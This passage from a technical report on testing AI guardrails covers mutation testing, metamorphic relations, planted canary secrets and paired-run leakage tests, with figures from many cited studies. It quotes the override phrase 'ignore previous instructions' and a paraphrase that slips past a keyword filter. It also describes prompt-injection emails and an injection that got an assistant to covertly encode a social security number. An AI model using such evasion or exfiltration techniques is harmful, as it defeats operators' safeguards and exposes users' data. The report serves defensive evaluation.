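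About 87% of the intended faults took effect, and the tests killed between 86% and 100% of those mutants. The remaining faults were excluded, but they are not necessarily equivalent mutants. A fault may have been excluded because the prompt was robust to it, because the language model wrote a poor mutant, or because the trial missed the change. If all the excluded faults were real and the tests would miss them, an overall score of 100% would fall to 87%.

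Another language model writes the tests from the same specification that lists the intended faults. High scores are less impressive if the test writer could see the faults in advance. A tester could reduce this problem by asking someone else to choose the faults after the tests are complete.

The same method would suit a guardrail that uses a language model as a judge. For example, AgentWatcher's judge has instructions to treat any work beyond the assigned task as a sign of injection. A semantic mutant could narrow that instruction to work that looks harmful. The tests would kill the mutant only if they included an injection that looks harmless, such as a request to add a book recommendation to a summary.

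### The argument from score to protection

Suppose a filter passes all its tests, and the tests kill every non-equivalent mutant. Someone who concludes that the filter will protect its operator is relying on three premises:

- Mutants resemble the faults that developers really make.
- Test suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults.
- Failures in service come from faults of this kind.

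There is reasonable evidence for the first two premises in ordinary software, though with important exceptions. The third is often false for guardrails.

### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If adding this test also killed new mutants, they called the real fault coupled to those mutants.

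They found such a link for 73% of the faults. Some of the link arose because a new test ran code that the earlier tests had never run, where it could expose many faults at once. The mutation score rose in 94% of cases when the added test reached new code, but in only 59% when it did not.

The other 95 faults had no such link. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could represent 32 of them. For the remaining 63, or 17.6% of all the faults, they found no suitable kind of mutant. In 37 of these cases, the developers had to modify or rewrite a wrong algorithm, and a small change to a correct algorithm seldom produces a similar fault.

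Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants resemble real faults, but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. The ten faults in the worked example are hand-picked, so the tests' score might understate how well they detect real faults. But Just and colleagues note that only one of the eight programs in the 2005 study contained real faults.

Easy mutants have the opposite effect. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) evaluated methods for ordering tests so that faults show up early. The methods appeared about 20% better on mutants than on Just and colleagues' 357 real faults. After the researchers removed trivial mutants and subsumed ones (a mutant is subsumed if every test that kills a particular other mutant also kills it), the methods appeared about 3% worse on mutants than on the real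 faults.

In the worked example, the mutant with no filter is subsumed. Any attack that exposes the missing normalisation step also exposes the missing filter, so killing that mutant requires no extra test. Excluding it reduces the mutation score from 6/9 to 5/8.

All this evidence about real faults comes from conventional programs. Shin argues that researchers need to collect real faults in self-driving systems before relying on mutation scores to certify those systems. Guardrails would need a similar collection, including faults in their settings, prompts and training data as well as their code.

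### Whether higher scores mean better tests

Just and colleagues also examined 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. But a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more faults simply because it contains more tests.

Papadakis and colleagues separated the effect of mutation score from that of test suite size, using real faults in Java and C programs. They drew 10,000 random test suites for each fault. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, it was only about 0.05 to 0.20. One reason was that only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, so killing most of the others had little to do with finding it.

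Very high scores were still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with randomly chosen suites of the same size. The top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. These averages exclude the 40% of Java faults and 13% of C faults for which there was no statistically significant improvement.

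A developer can therefore use surviving mutants to improve a guardrail's tests, but a difference between scores of 67% and 75% means little. Comparing suites of different sizes is even less informative. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiment would have been fairer if it had compared the developer-style suite with other suites of the same size.

### Whether failures in service come from such faults

Suppose a keyword filter converts each text to lower case and blocks it if it contains any of five phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". Its tests are one attack with each phrase, a sixth attack in capital letters and five harmless emails. A tester creates eight mutants. Five each omit a different phrase, one skips the conversion to lower case, one swaps the two verdicts and one does no filtering. The tests kill all eight, so the mutation score is 100%.

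An attacker then writes, "The guidance you received earlier no longer applies." The filter allows it, as it would any other paraphrase that avoids the five phrases, even though the code works as its developer intended. The filter's recall is 10% if one attack in ten contains a listed phrase and 90% if nine in ten do, but the mutation score is 100% in both cases.

Because no mutants survive, mutation testing gives the developer no reason to add a paraphrase to the tests. If the developer adds one anyway and requires the filter to block it, the test will fail on the original filter. That failure is useful, but it depends on knowing that the paraphrase is an attack, and mutation testing works without that knowledge.

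The filter's weakness resembles the wrong algorithms that Just and colleagues could not represent with mutants. Its developer chose to look for phrases, but whether an instruction is an attack depends on who has the authority to give it. Mutating the list of phrases can show whether the tests would notice if a listed phrase were removed, but not which phrases nobody thought to include.

Guardrails fail this way in practice. The hand-written rules that Yang tested missed far more dangerous actions in an outside collection than in the one used to patch them. In Biswas's tests, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly all jailbreaks but missed most instructions inside documents. Both failures can occur when no component is broken. An adaptive attacker would look for such gaps.

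Other failures come from the kinds of fault that mutants imitate. Kahani and Bagherzadeh drew their list of faults from agent code and problems developers reported, though they did not estimate how much harm such faults cause. Suppose a working filter misses 30% of attacks, and half of all attacks arrive in tool outputs. If a faulty update makes the filter skip tool outputs, it will miss all of those attacks and 30% of the rest, or 65% overall. A test that kills the corresponding mutant would also catch this update before release, which would keep the miss rate at 30%.

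## Metamorphic testing: checking that related inputs get consistent verdicts

The keyword filter in the last example had a perfect mutation score because neither its tests nor its mutants involved paraphrases. Metamorphic testing can generate tests with paraphrases automatically. A tester takes an email that contains an instruction to the assistant, rewords it, and gives both versions to the filter. If both versions deserve the same verdict and the filter blocks only one, the tester can tell that the filter made a mistake without knowing which verdict is wrong.

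### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs on related inputs must be related. For example, sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every number x. If a program returns 0.964 for the sine of 1.3 and 0.946 for the sine of π − 1.3, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without looking up either.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation for a program f as an implication:

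Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The tester uses a source input, x₁, to make a follow-up input, x₂, that satisfies Rᵢ. The test fails if Rₒ does not hold. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that the metamorphic relation must be a necessary property of any correct program. Otherwise a failed test would not prove that the program has a fault.

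For an injection filter, f(x) is either "allow" or "block". Take the supplier's email asking an assistant to bring a payment date forward. The correct verdict depends on what the user asked for and what company policy permits, and the tester may know neither. But if the tester only turns the email's bullet points into a paragraph, the correct verdict should stay the same, whatever it is. Here Rᵢ is "x₂ is x₁ in a different layout, with the same sender and the same user request", and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). Metamorphic testing therefore suits injection filters well, as long as the tester keeps the circumstances fixed. (A tester can apply the same idea to leakage by running a system twice with different secrets.)

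A tester only has to write a relation once, and Terragni points out that a single relation can generate millions of tests without any labels. Making valid pairs is difficult, though. A tester can negate a number exactly, so a program that gives different squares for x and −x is certainly faulty. But there is no exact procedure for rewording an email without changing its meaning, so a guardrail that gives different verdicts on two versions may not be faulty.

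### Four relations for injection filters

| Relation | Change to the source text | Required result | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Put it in other words or another format | Same verdict | The change affects who is asking for what, or whether the model obeys |
| Added attack | Insert an attack | The suspicion score does not fall | The new text cancels an attack that was already there |
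| Added harmless text | Insert harmless text into something the filter blocks | The filter still blocks it | The new text changes what the model does with the rest |
| Quotation | Quote an unauthorised instruction instead of issuing it | The filter blocks the issued version and allows the quoted one | The model obeys quoted instructions |

The added-attack relation usually holds, but not always. Suppose an email tells the assistant to forward a password, and the tester inserts a line telling it to take no action on the email. Neither instruction has any authority, but a model that obeys the new line will forward nothing, so a filter that scores likely harm could reasonably give the changed email a lower score.

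*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment similar to a test of the harmless-text relation. It used five language models as guardrails against harmful requests rather than injections. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added, as in a system that looks up documents before it answers. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guardrails. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten.

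The researchers could count these changes without labels, but they needed labels to tell which were for the worse. Every request was harmful, so the changes from "unsafe" to "safe", 72% on average, were for the worse, and the rest corrected an earlier mistake. When the researchers tested the guardrails on models' replies, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts, and 64% of a hand-labelled sample of 150 changes were for the worse. Injection detectors may have the same weakness. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI's detector gave the same instructions far lower scores inside coherent text than inside neutral padding.

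The quotation relation concerns the difference between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech (2024)* examines replies that repeat a hateful or false statement to rebut it. Automatic classifiers may mistake these replies for the statement itself. A filter makes a similar mistake when it blocks a security tutorial for quoting an attack. The tester has to know that the issued version lacks authority and that the writer of the quoted version is only describing it.

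### Rewording can change an attack's effect

A reworded attack can keep its meaning for a person but affect a language model differently. Some of the injections that Biswas's program rewrote as innocuous prose still worked on the models, but evidently not all did. Format can matter too. In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, the models most likely to follow injected instructions were small ones that read the pages as plain text.

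Suppose a filter blocks an injection that the model would obey but allows a rewording that the model would ignore. Under a definition based on authority, both texts are attacks, so the pair is valid and the filter has missed one. But the miss does no harm, so fixing it would not make the filter more protective. Although the two verdicts are inconsistent, together they prevent harm without raising an unnecessary alarm.

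To test whether the filter adds protection, a tester should therefore give both versions to the unprotected model. If the model obeys both and the filter blocks only one, the violation is a real gap in protection. This check requires extra runs, but seeing whether an assistant forwarded an email is often easier than deciding who had the authority to ask for it.

Some safety tools use this fragility. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models (2026)* describes JailGuard, which makes several altered versions of an input and compares the model's responses to them. JailGuard treats diverging responses as a sign of an attack.

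Rewording can also change the meaning by accident. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's pairs of business emails differed only in one clause about whether company rules had authorised a reply. If an automatic paraphraser softened that clause, the original and the paraphrase could deserve different verdicts, and a filter that correctly gave different verdicts would appear to have failed.

### What a violation proves

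Suppose a tester runs N pairs of texts under the rewording relation. The filter gives different verdicts on a share v of the pairs, and a share q of these violations are valid, meaning that the two texts really deserve the same verdict. In every valid violation, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. There are N × v × q valid violations and 2N verdicts, so

error rate ≥ v × q ÷ 2.

If 18% of pairs are violations and 60% of those are valid, the error rate is at least 5.4%. For example, 1,000 pairs would contain 180 violations, of which 108 are valid. Each valid violation includes at least one wrong verdict, so at least 108 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong.

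| Result | Pairs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's verdicts differ, correct verdicts are the same | 108 | 108 |
| Filter's verdicts differ, correct verdicts differ too | 72 | 0 to 144 |
| Filter's verdicts are the same | 820 | 0 to 1,640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108 to 1,892 |

The filter could be wrong about both texts in every pair where its verdicts agree and in all 72 invalid violations. The true error rate could therefore be anything from 5.4% to 94.6%, so the test gives a lower bound but no useful upper bound.

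The minimum number of errors rises if some of the pairs with matching verdicts are also invalid, meaning that their two texts should have received different verdicts. The filter must be wrong about one text in each of those pairs. If 41 of the 820 matching pairs were invalid, the filter would have made at least 149 errors, or 7.5%. Testers seldom look for these cases because they usually review only the violations.

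To estimate q, the tester reviews a sample of violations and decides whether the two texts in each pair deserve the same verdict. The tester can sometimes do this without knowing the correct verdict, as with the supplier's email. It also takes less work than labelling every text, since the example has 2,000 texts but only 180 violations.

The floor is an error rate on the tester's pairs, not on live traffic. All 108 errors could be on follow-up texts, and if these contain wording that nobody would send, the filter might make far fewer errors in service. The floor also combines misses with false alarms. If the tester knows that all the source texts and their rewordings are attacks, the errors must all be misses.

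A violation proves less when only the score changes and the verdict stays the same. For example, if a filter blocks any text that scores at least 0.5, and adding an attack to a text lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.90, the filter still blocks the text. The score moved in the wrong direction, but neither verdict is necessarily wrong.

### How many violations are real faults

The figures of 18% and 60% come from Cho and colleagues, who reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on the language models GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated sentiment, and identified how two things in a text were related. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, and the rates for individual relations ranged from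 0% to 80%.

The researchers then reviewed 967 violations by hand (937 in the paper's introduction) and judged that 62% revealed a real fault, which the introduction rounds to 60%. This percentage is q in the formula, the share of violations that are valid, not the models' accuracy or the share of all pairs that were valid. The researchers drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation so that the most frequently violated relations wouldn't dominate the sample. Multiplying 18% by 60% therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often the tests found a real fault.

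Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe one of the real faults. They gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown", because the sentence did not name any. When they added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque".

Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. In one test, a step meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about the capital of Chile almost unreadable. Others came from comparing free-text answers, which isn't necessary when testing a filter that only allows or blocks. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so someone testing a guardrail has to review a sample of the violations found rather than assume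 that 60% will be valid.

Repeating the tests does not separate real faults from false alarms. The researchers reran about 99,000 tests that had shown violations nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Of the violations they had judged to be real faults, 21% failed every time, compared with 46% of those caused by faulty changes to the input. A pair of inputs made invalid by a faulty change stays invalid on every run, so a persistent violation may be more likely to be a false alarm.

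The source texts came from labelled datasets, so the researchers could also check how many errors the relations missed. About 37% of the answers to source inputs were wrong according to the labels, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those cases, probably because a model that misunderstands a passage usually misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable alternatives missing from the labels. But the result was similar when the model had to choose one of three fixed answers about a pair of sentences. About 29% of its source answers were wrong, and the relation held in roughly four-fifths of those cases.

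The relations also revealed errors that the labels could not, because the datasets had no labels for the follow-up inputs. In about 11% of the tests, the source answer was right but the relation failed, which usually points to a wrong answer on the follow-up input.

### Paraphrases and six guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applied the rewording relation to six guard models. These models estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply is safe, so they screen for harmful content rather than injection attacks. A reply counts as safe if it scores at least 0.5. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are harmless refusals, so the second verdict was wrong.

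For the main experiment, the small language model Qwen 1.5 4B wrote replies to a set of prompts and then paraphrased the replies. The researchers counted a flip if at least one paraphrase of a reply received a different verdict from the original. They grouped the results by the original reply's score, treating scores up to 0.25 as confidently unsafe, scores of 0.75 or more as confidently safe, and scores in between as ambiguous.

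| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The high rates for confidently unsafe replies are worrying because they suggest that a guard model can label a reply unsafe with high confidence and still allow a paraphrase of it. But the rates are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that this group contained few replies and that the rates are therefore imprecise.

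The error floor is also lower than half of these rates, because each reply had several paraphrases. If a guard model judges a reply and ten paraphrases, and only one verdict differs, the tester can be sure of just one error in 11 verdicts. In general, when all the texts in a set deserve the same verdict, the guard model makes at least as many errors as there are verdicts in the minority.

Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning. The small model that wrote them also judged whether they were equivalent to the originals. When Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. Accepting only judgements made with at least 98% confidence raised that share to 92%, but the judge then accepted fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs. In a separate test with unusual writing styles,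 "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and its safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence would let authorised people in, so the two may well deserve different verdicts.

The rates in each group also depend on how spread out a guard model's scores are. Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling, which can pull scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so every verdict stays the same. For the larger ShieldGemma model, the flip rate among ambiguous replies still fell from 50% to 3%, because many replies had moved from one group to another. To compare guard models, a tester should use the flip rate over a common set of replies instead of the rates in each group.

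### Earlier tests of content moderation

Researchers used metamorphic testing on commercial filters before most companies had guardrails for language models. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang et al., 2023) tested software that detects abuse, spam and pornography. The researchers read 2,000 messages from public collections and found 121 toxic ones whose writers seemed to have altered them to avoid detection. From these alterations they derived 11 relations, each requiring the software to flag an altered text if it flagged the original.

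With the most effective alterations, Google's software allowed up to 84% of the altered texts, Huawei's up to 83%, and Baidu's about half. The software had correctly flagged the original texts as toxic, so each inconsistent verdict was a miss, provided that the altered text was still toxic. Annotators rated a sample of the altered texts 4.5 out of 5 for toxicity on average.

However, the rates leave out misses on the original texts. Google's software flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts but only 168 of 537 pornographic ones. It missed the other 69% of the pornographic texts, and the researchers excluded all of these from the test. Software that detects only the most obvious texts could therefore have a low error rate under this method, as long as it still detects them after they are altered.

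Wang and colleagues also retrained an abuse detector on 300 altered texts that had fooled it. Its error rates fell from between 12% and 81%, depending on the alteration, to 6% or less, and its accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed. But they tested it on the same kinds of alteration they had used for training. Shire and Kim's retrained detectors improved much less on texts from other sources.

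Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, extended the method to recorded speech, with 14 relations and five commercial services. Average error rates ranged from 17% for Nextdata to 51% for Tencent. (The abstract presents these averages as maximums, but some alterations produced error rates of up to 100%.)

Test pairs were easier to validate in both studies than they are for an injection filter. An altered insult is still an insult if people can understand it, so human annotators can decide whether the pair is valid. A pair with an altered injection is valid only if the injection still works on a language model, which a person may not be able to predict from reading it.

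### A filter that allows everything

The most serious limitation of same-verdict tests is that a filter can pass them all by ignoring its input. A filter that allows everything gives the same verdict on a text and any rewording of it, so its violation rate is zero even though its recall is also zero. Similarly, a program that returns zero for every number satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x).

This can happen to a real guardrail if its developers train it for consistency. Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give every paraphrase of a reply the same target score, and tried several ways of choosing the target. When the target was the average of the paraphrases' scores, flips among ambiguous replies fell from 52% to 14% for the larger models and from 59% to 3% for the smaller ones. But accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark also fell by about 1%. Pinneri and Louizos explain that averaging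 tended to raise scores, which made the models more likely to call everything safe. Some models no longer rated any of the replies as confidently unsafe.

A target that depended on how the scores were distributed, and usually leaned towards caution, worked better. It reduced flips among ambiguous replies less than the average did, to about 30%, but raised accuracy by 2–3%. A developer who looked only at these flip rates would have chosen the average and got less accurate guard models.

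Even the better method may not have made the verdicts more consistent overall. Among replies that the guard models originally classed as safe, flips became more common in five of the six models. The reported improvement is an average that weights the three score groups equally, so total flips could have increased if most replies were in the safe group.

The moderation tests have the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues started with toxic texts that the software flagged and counted only the altered versions it allowed as failures, so software that flags everything would get a perfect result. When they retrained an audio model on altered clips, it missed far fewer toxic ones, but its average error rate on harmless clips rose from about 1.4% to 3.3%. There were only about 20 harmless clips for most alterations, so this increase is uncertain. If it is real, it could easily outweigh the benefit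 in a service where toxic clips are rare.

### Directional relations and known cases

A tester can rule out such filters with relations that require the verdict to change. Zheng and colleagues describe CheckList, a method for testing language software that combines invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, with directional tests, where it should change in a particular way.

Some directional relations are too weak to catch a filter that gives every text a score of zero. Such a filter satisfies the rule that adding an attack must not lower the score. It also satisfies the rule about harmless text, because that rule applies only to blocked texts and the filter blocks nothing. The tester needs a stricter added-attack relation: if the filter allows a harmless text, it must block the same text after the tester inserts an attack. A filter that allows everything fails this test every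 time. It also fails the quotation relation, because it allows both the quoted instruction and the issued one. A filter that blocks everything fails the quotation relation too, but it passes the stricter added-attack test because it never allows the harmless text.

These stricter relations require some knowledge of correct verdicts, since the tester has to know that the inserted text is an attack. A few cases with known correct verdicts provide similar information. If a tester collects ten obvious attacks and ten clearly harmless emails, a filter that gives every text the same verdict will get half of them wrong. For language models, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* proposes basing such cases on the developers' published safety claims, which help a tester decide which prompts a model should refuse.

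Known cases are more useful when combined with the rewording relation. If the tester makes 50 valid rewordings of each of the 20 texts, the result is 1,000 additional labelled tests, because every rewording has the same correct verdict as its original. The earlier keyword filter might get all 20 originals right, but it would fail on many of the reworded attacks. The tester could also count misses and false alarms separately instead of calculating a floor. But 500 rewordings of ten attacks would give a less reliable estimate of the overall miss rate than 500 independent attacks.

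Terragni recommends rerunning the same relations after an update and watching for changes in the violation rate. A developer does not need to remove every invalid pair for this comparison, because the same pairs are present before and after the update. The known cases are still necessary, since a lower violation rate could mean either that the filter has become more consistent or that it now allows nearly everything.

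Even with all four relations and some known cases, the tests cover only the kinds of attack the tester starts with. If every source attack is a command, the reworded versions will be commands too, and none will resemble the false refund claim in Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' example, in which a buyer overstates the amount without telling the agent to do anything. A filter that catches every command but misses every false claim could pass all the tests, even if false claims are common in deployment.

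## Testing leakage filters with planted secrets and paired runs

Metamorphic tests of an injection filter need someone to judge whether a reworded attack is still an attack. Leakage is easier to test in one respect, because the tester can choose the secret. If a tester puts an invented access key in an assistant's instructions, any reply that contains the key has disclosed it, and nobody has to label the reply. This supplies the missing test oracle, but only for disclosures the tester can recognise.

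### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose a company's assistant has access to a confidential note saying "We will close the Leeds factory in May", and an employee asks it for advice.

| Kind of disclosure | What the reply contains | Can a string match detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The sentence itself | Yes |
| Encoded | The sentence written backwards, or in base64 (a standard code for data) | Only if the test reverses that code |
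| Reworded | "Production in Leeds stops this spring" | Only if the tester listed that wording |
| Inferred | Advice not to buy a house near the factory | No |

Even a verbatim match proves a leak only if the string could not have entered the reply another way. A four-digit PIN can turn up by chance in an order number, but a random string of 16 letters and digits almost certainly won't, because it has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values. The tester must also keep the string out of the user's messages, because the assistant might repeat it from there. With these precautions, string matching can prove a leak but not rule one out, which makes it a necessity oracle in Howden's sense.

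Testers can extend the match by stripping out spaces and punctuation before searching for the secret, and by decoding any base64 once, as Feng and Stiller (2026) do in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. This check would still miss a secret encoded twice or spelled out in words.

An attacker can have a secret encoded in a way that no tester anticipated. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) used prompt injection to make an assistant encode a social security number in a prearranged feature of its output. When the assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials, although direct requests never produced it.

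### Planted secrets in training data

The use of planted secrets comes from research on memorisation. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted strings in a language model's training data to test whether it would memorise rare private text, such as one person's card number. They called these strings canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas.

The tester first chooses a format with gaps, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills the gaps at random. The tester then adds the sentence to the training data, perhaps several times, and trains the model in the usual way. Finally, the tester ranks the planted number among all the numbers that could have filled the gaps, according to how probable the model makes each one. The result is the secret's exposure:

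exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

With a billion possible numbers, a secret that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks thousandth has an exposure of about 20. A high exposure can reveal partial memorisation even if the model never writes the secret out. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to find traces of planted codes that do not appear in a model's responses.

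Carlini and colleagues applied the method to Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in Gmail. They planted random word sequences among over a billion training sequences, with each appearing between one and 10,000 times. Exposure was negligible for the rarest secrets and reached 10 for the most frequent. At an exposure of 10, a planted phrase was about 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative, but still far too unlikely for their methods to extract.

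They also found that strings very unlike the rest of the training data approximate the worst case, while strings that resemble it give something closer to an average.

### Planted secrets behind a filter

To test a leakage filter, the tester plants a secret where the assistant will read it, such as in its instructions, a customer's record or a tool's response. The tester then sends the assistant a range of requests and saves each reply before and after filtering. Searching the unfiltered replies for the secret shows how many leaks the filter could have stopped, and searching the filtered replies shows how many it missed.

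If the secret appears in 80 of 500 drafts and in 12 of the filtered replies, the filter's miss rate on verbatim leaks is 12 ÷ 80, or 15%. Its recall, the share of these leaks that it prevented, is 85%. The tester needs no labels to calculate either figure. False alarms are harder to count, because a blocked draft without the planted string may contain a reworded version of it or some other confidential information.

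Some guardrails, such as Vigil and Rebuff, use planted secrets in live operation. They put a random marker in the assistant's instructions and search the replies for it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that Vigil's check missed leaks of the instructions even after a change meant to make the model repeat the marker along with them. An attacker can also ask for the instructions in a transformed form, which a plain-text search will not find.

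### How well filters detect personal data

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) planted 11 types of invented personal data in prompts to six models and ran 100 tests of each type per model. On average, the models repeated the data in 52% of tests when asked for it outright and in 86% when asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then compared five filters on the outputs.

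| Filter | Average recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word counts | 32% | 0.31 |
| Hand-written rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Small language model as judge (o4-mini) | 49% | 0.68 |
| GLiNER2, a model that finds names and similar items | 56% | 0.84 |
| Large language model as judge (Claude Opus) | 85% | 0.74 |

The risk-weighted score gives phone numbers three times the weight of names, and card numbers nine times. The judge with the highest recall came second on this score, because it sometimes missed the most sensitive items. It also scored above 0.99 on the outputs of two models but only 0.26 on those of DeepSeek-R1, so an operator who changes models should test the filter again.

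These tests counted only verbatim leaks, and the prompts presented each item as the user's own, as in "my email is". An ordinary assistant would not be leaking anything by giving users their own email address when they ask for it. The tests counted this as a leak because the researchers assumed a policy against restating any personal data. A planted secret shows that information came out, but the tester still has to specify who may receive it.

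The wording around a secret can change the test result as much as the choice of filter. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a small model that labels personal data and passwords in text.

| Test text | Recall |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark of invented personal data | 98.0% |
| Short text with a clue before the item ("This is my home landline number:") | 86.3% |
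| Short text with the clue after the item | 70.5% |
| The item alone | 58.4% |
| Digits written as words | 67.4% |
| Unusual spacing | 63.1% |

For passwords and access keys, recall was 71% with a clue before the item and 36% without one. A tester who always plants "The password is" followed by a random string could therefore greatly overestimate how many bare passwords the filter would catch.

Planted strings can also be harder to detect than real secrets. OpenAI trained its filter not to flag placeholders and sample keys, so the filter may correctly ignore a planted key that looks like an example from a manual. The tester would then record a miss that is weak evidence of how it handles real keys. On the other hand, a random string stands out more than a confidential project name made of ordinary words. The safest choice is an invented secret with the same format and context as the real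 ones.

Recall on planted data also doesn't measure false alarms. *SafeGPT* (2026) reports that its filter for companies caught 70.0% of unsafe prompts in a simulated set of personal data, compared with 66.7% for simple pattern matching, a difference of two prompts out of 60. On a second set of business scenarios, the filter did worse than random flagging would have, catching 68.2% of unsafe prompts but also flagging 78.6% of safe ones.

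### What a search that finds nothing covers

Feng and Stiller measured how often a limited search overlooks a leak. They trained language models to memorise 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them, then sent each model the same 4,096 prompts about each secret. Of the 48 combinations of secret and model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt.

A tester who tried 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would have missed every leak for about 41% of those 30. Some combinations leaked on very few prompts. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a tester has to try 3,892 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

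By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if 256 prompts chosen at random from the 4,096 cause no leaks, then at 95% confidence up to 46 of the 4,096 could still cause one.

Even a complete check covers only the listed prompts and the test conditions. One of the 48 combinations leaked once when the researchers ran prompts in groups of eight, but never when they ran them one at a time. A separate automated search, which wrote its own prompts, also recovered that secret. These experiments tested models without a filter, but a small test can also miss a filter's rare failures.

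### Noninterference and paired runs

To test for inferred disclosure, the tester can change the secret and check whether what an observer sees also changes. Planted strings and a longer list of codes don't help with this kind of disclosure.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined the ideal, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. A tester can check this for a particular sequence of commands by deleting the first group's commands and seeing whether the second group's view stays the same.

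For an assistant that produces random outputs, a corresponding rule is that for any question q, any two secrets s₁ and s₂, and every possible output y,

P(y | q, s₁) = P(y | q, s₂)

where y is what the user receives after filtering, including any notice that the filter blocked a reply.

A single reply can't show whether a system satisfies this rule. "I would wait a few months before buying a house" reveals something if the assistant says it only when it knows the factory will close, but not if it says it to everyone. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) formalize this point by treating noninterference as a property of sets of runs, since whether a system may produce one run depends on which other runs it produces. For a system without randomness, two runs can be enough to show a violation if they use the same question and different secrets but produce different outputs.

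Paired runs are a form of metamorphic testing. The two inputs differ only in the secret, and the outputs should match. The tester keeps the question, model, filter settings and all other documents the same. Secrets of similar length and format are best, since a difference in length could itself affect the output.

When outputs are random, a leakage test needs to compare how often each reply occurs, not just which replies are possible. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that considers only possible outputs. But if it chooses each option a third of the time, its output equals the secret two-thirds of the time, so it still leaks information.

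### A worked example

A tester gives the assistant one of two notes, one saying that the Leeds factory will close and the other that it will expand, and asks whether to buy a house nearby. The tester decides in advance to count replies that advise waiting. After filtering, 30 of 200 replies advise waiting with the closure note, compared with 10 of 200 with the expansion note.

The rates are 15% and 5%, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the note made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 40 ÷ 400, or 10%, and the standard error of the difference would be

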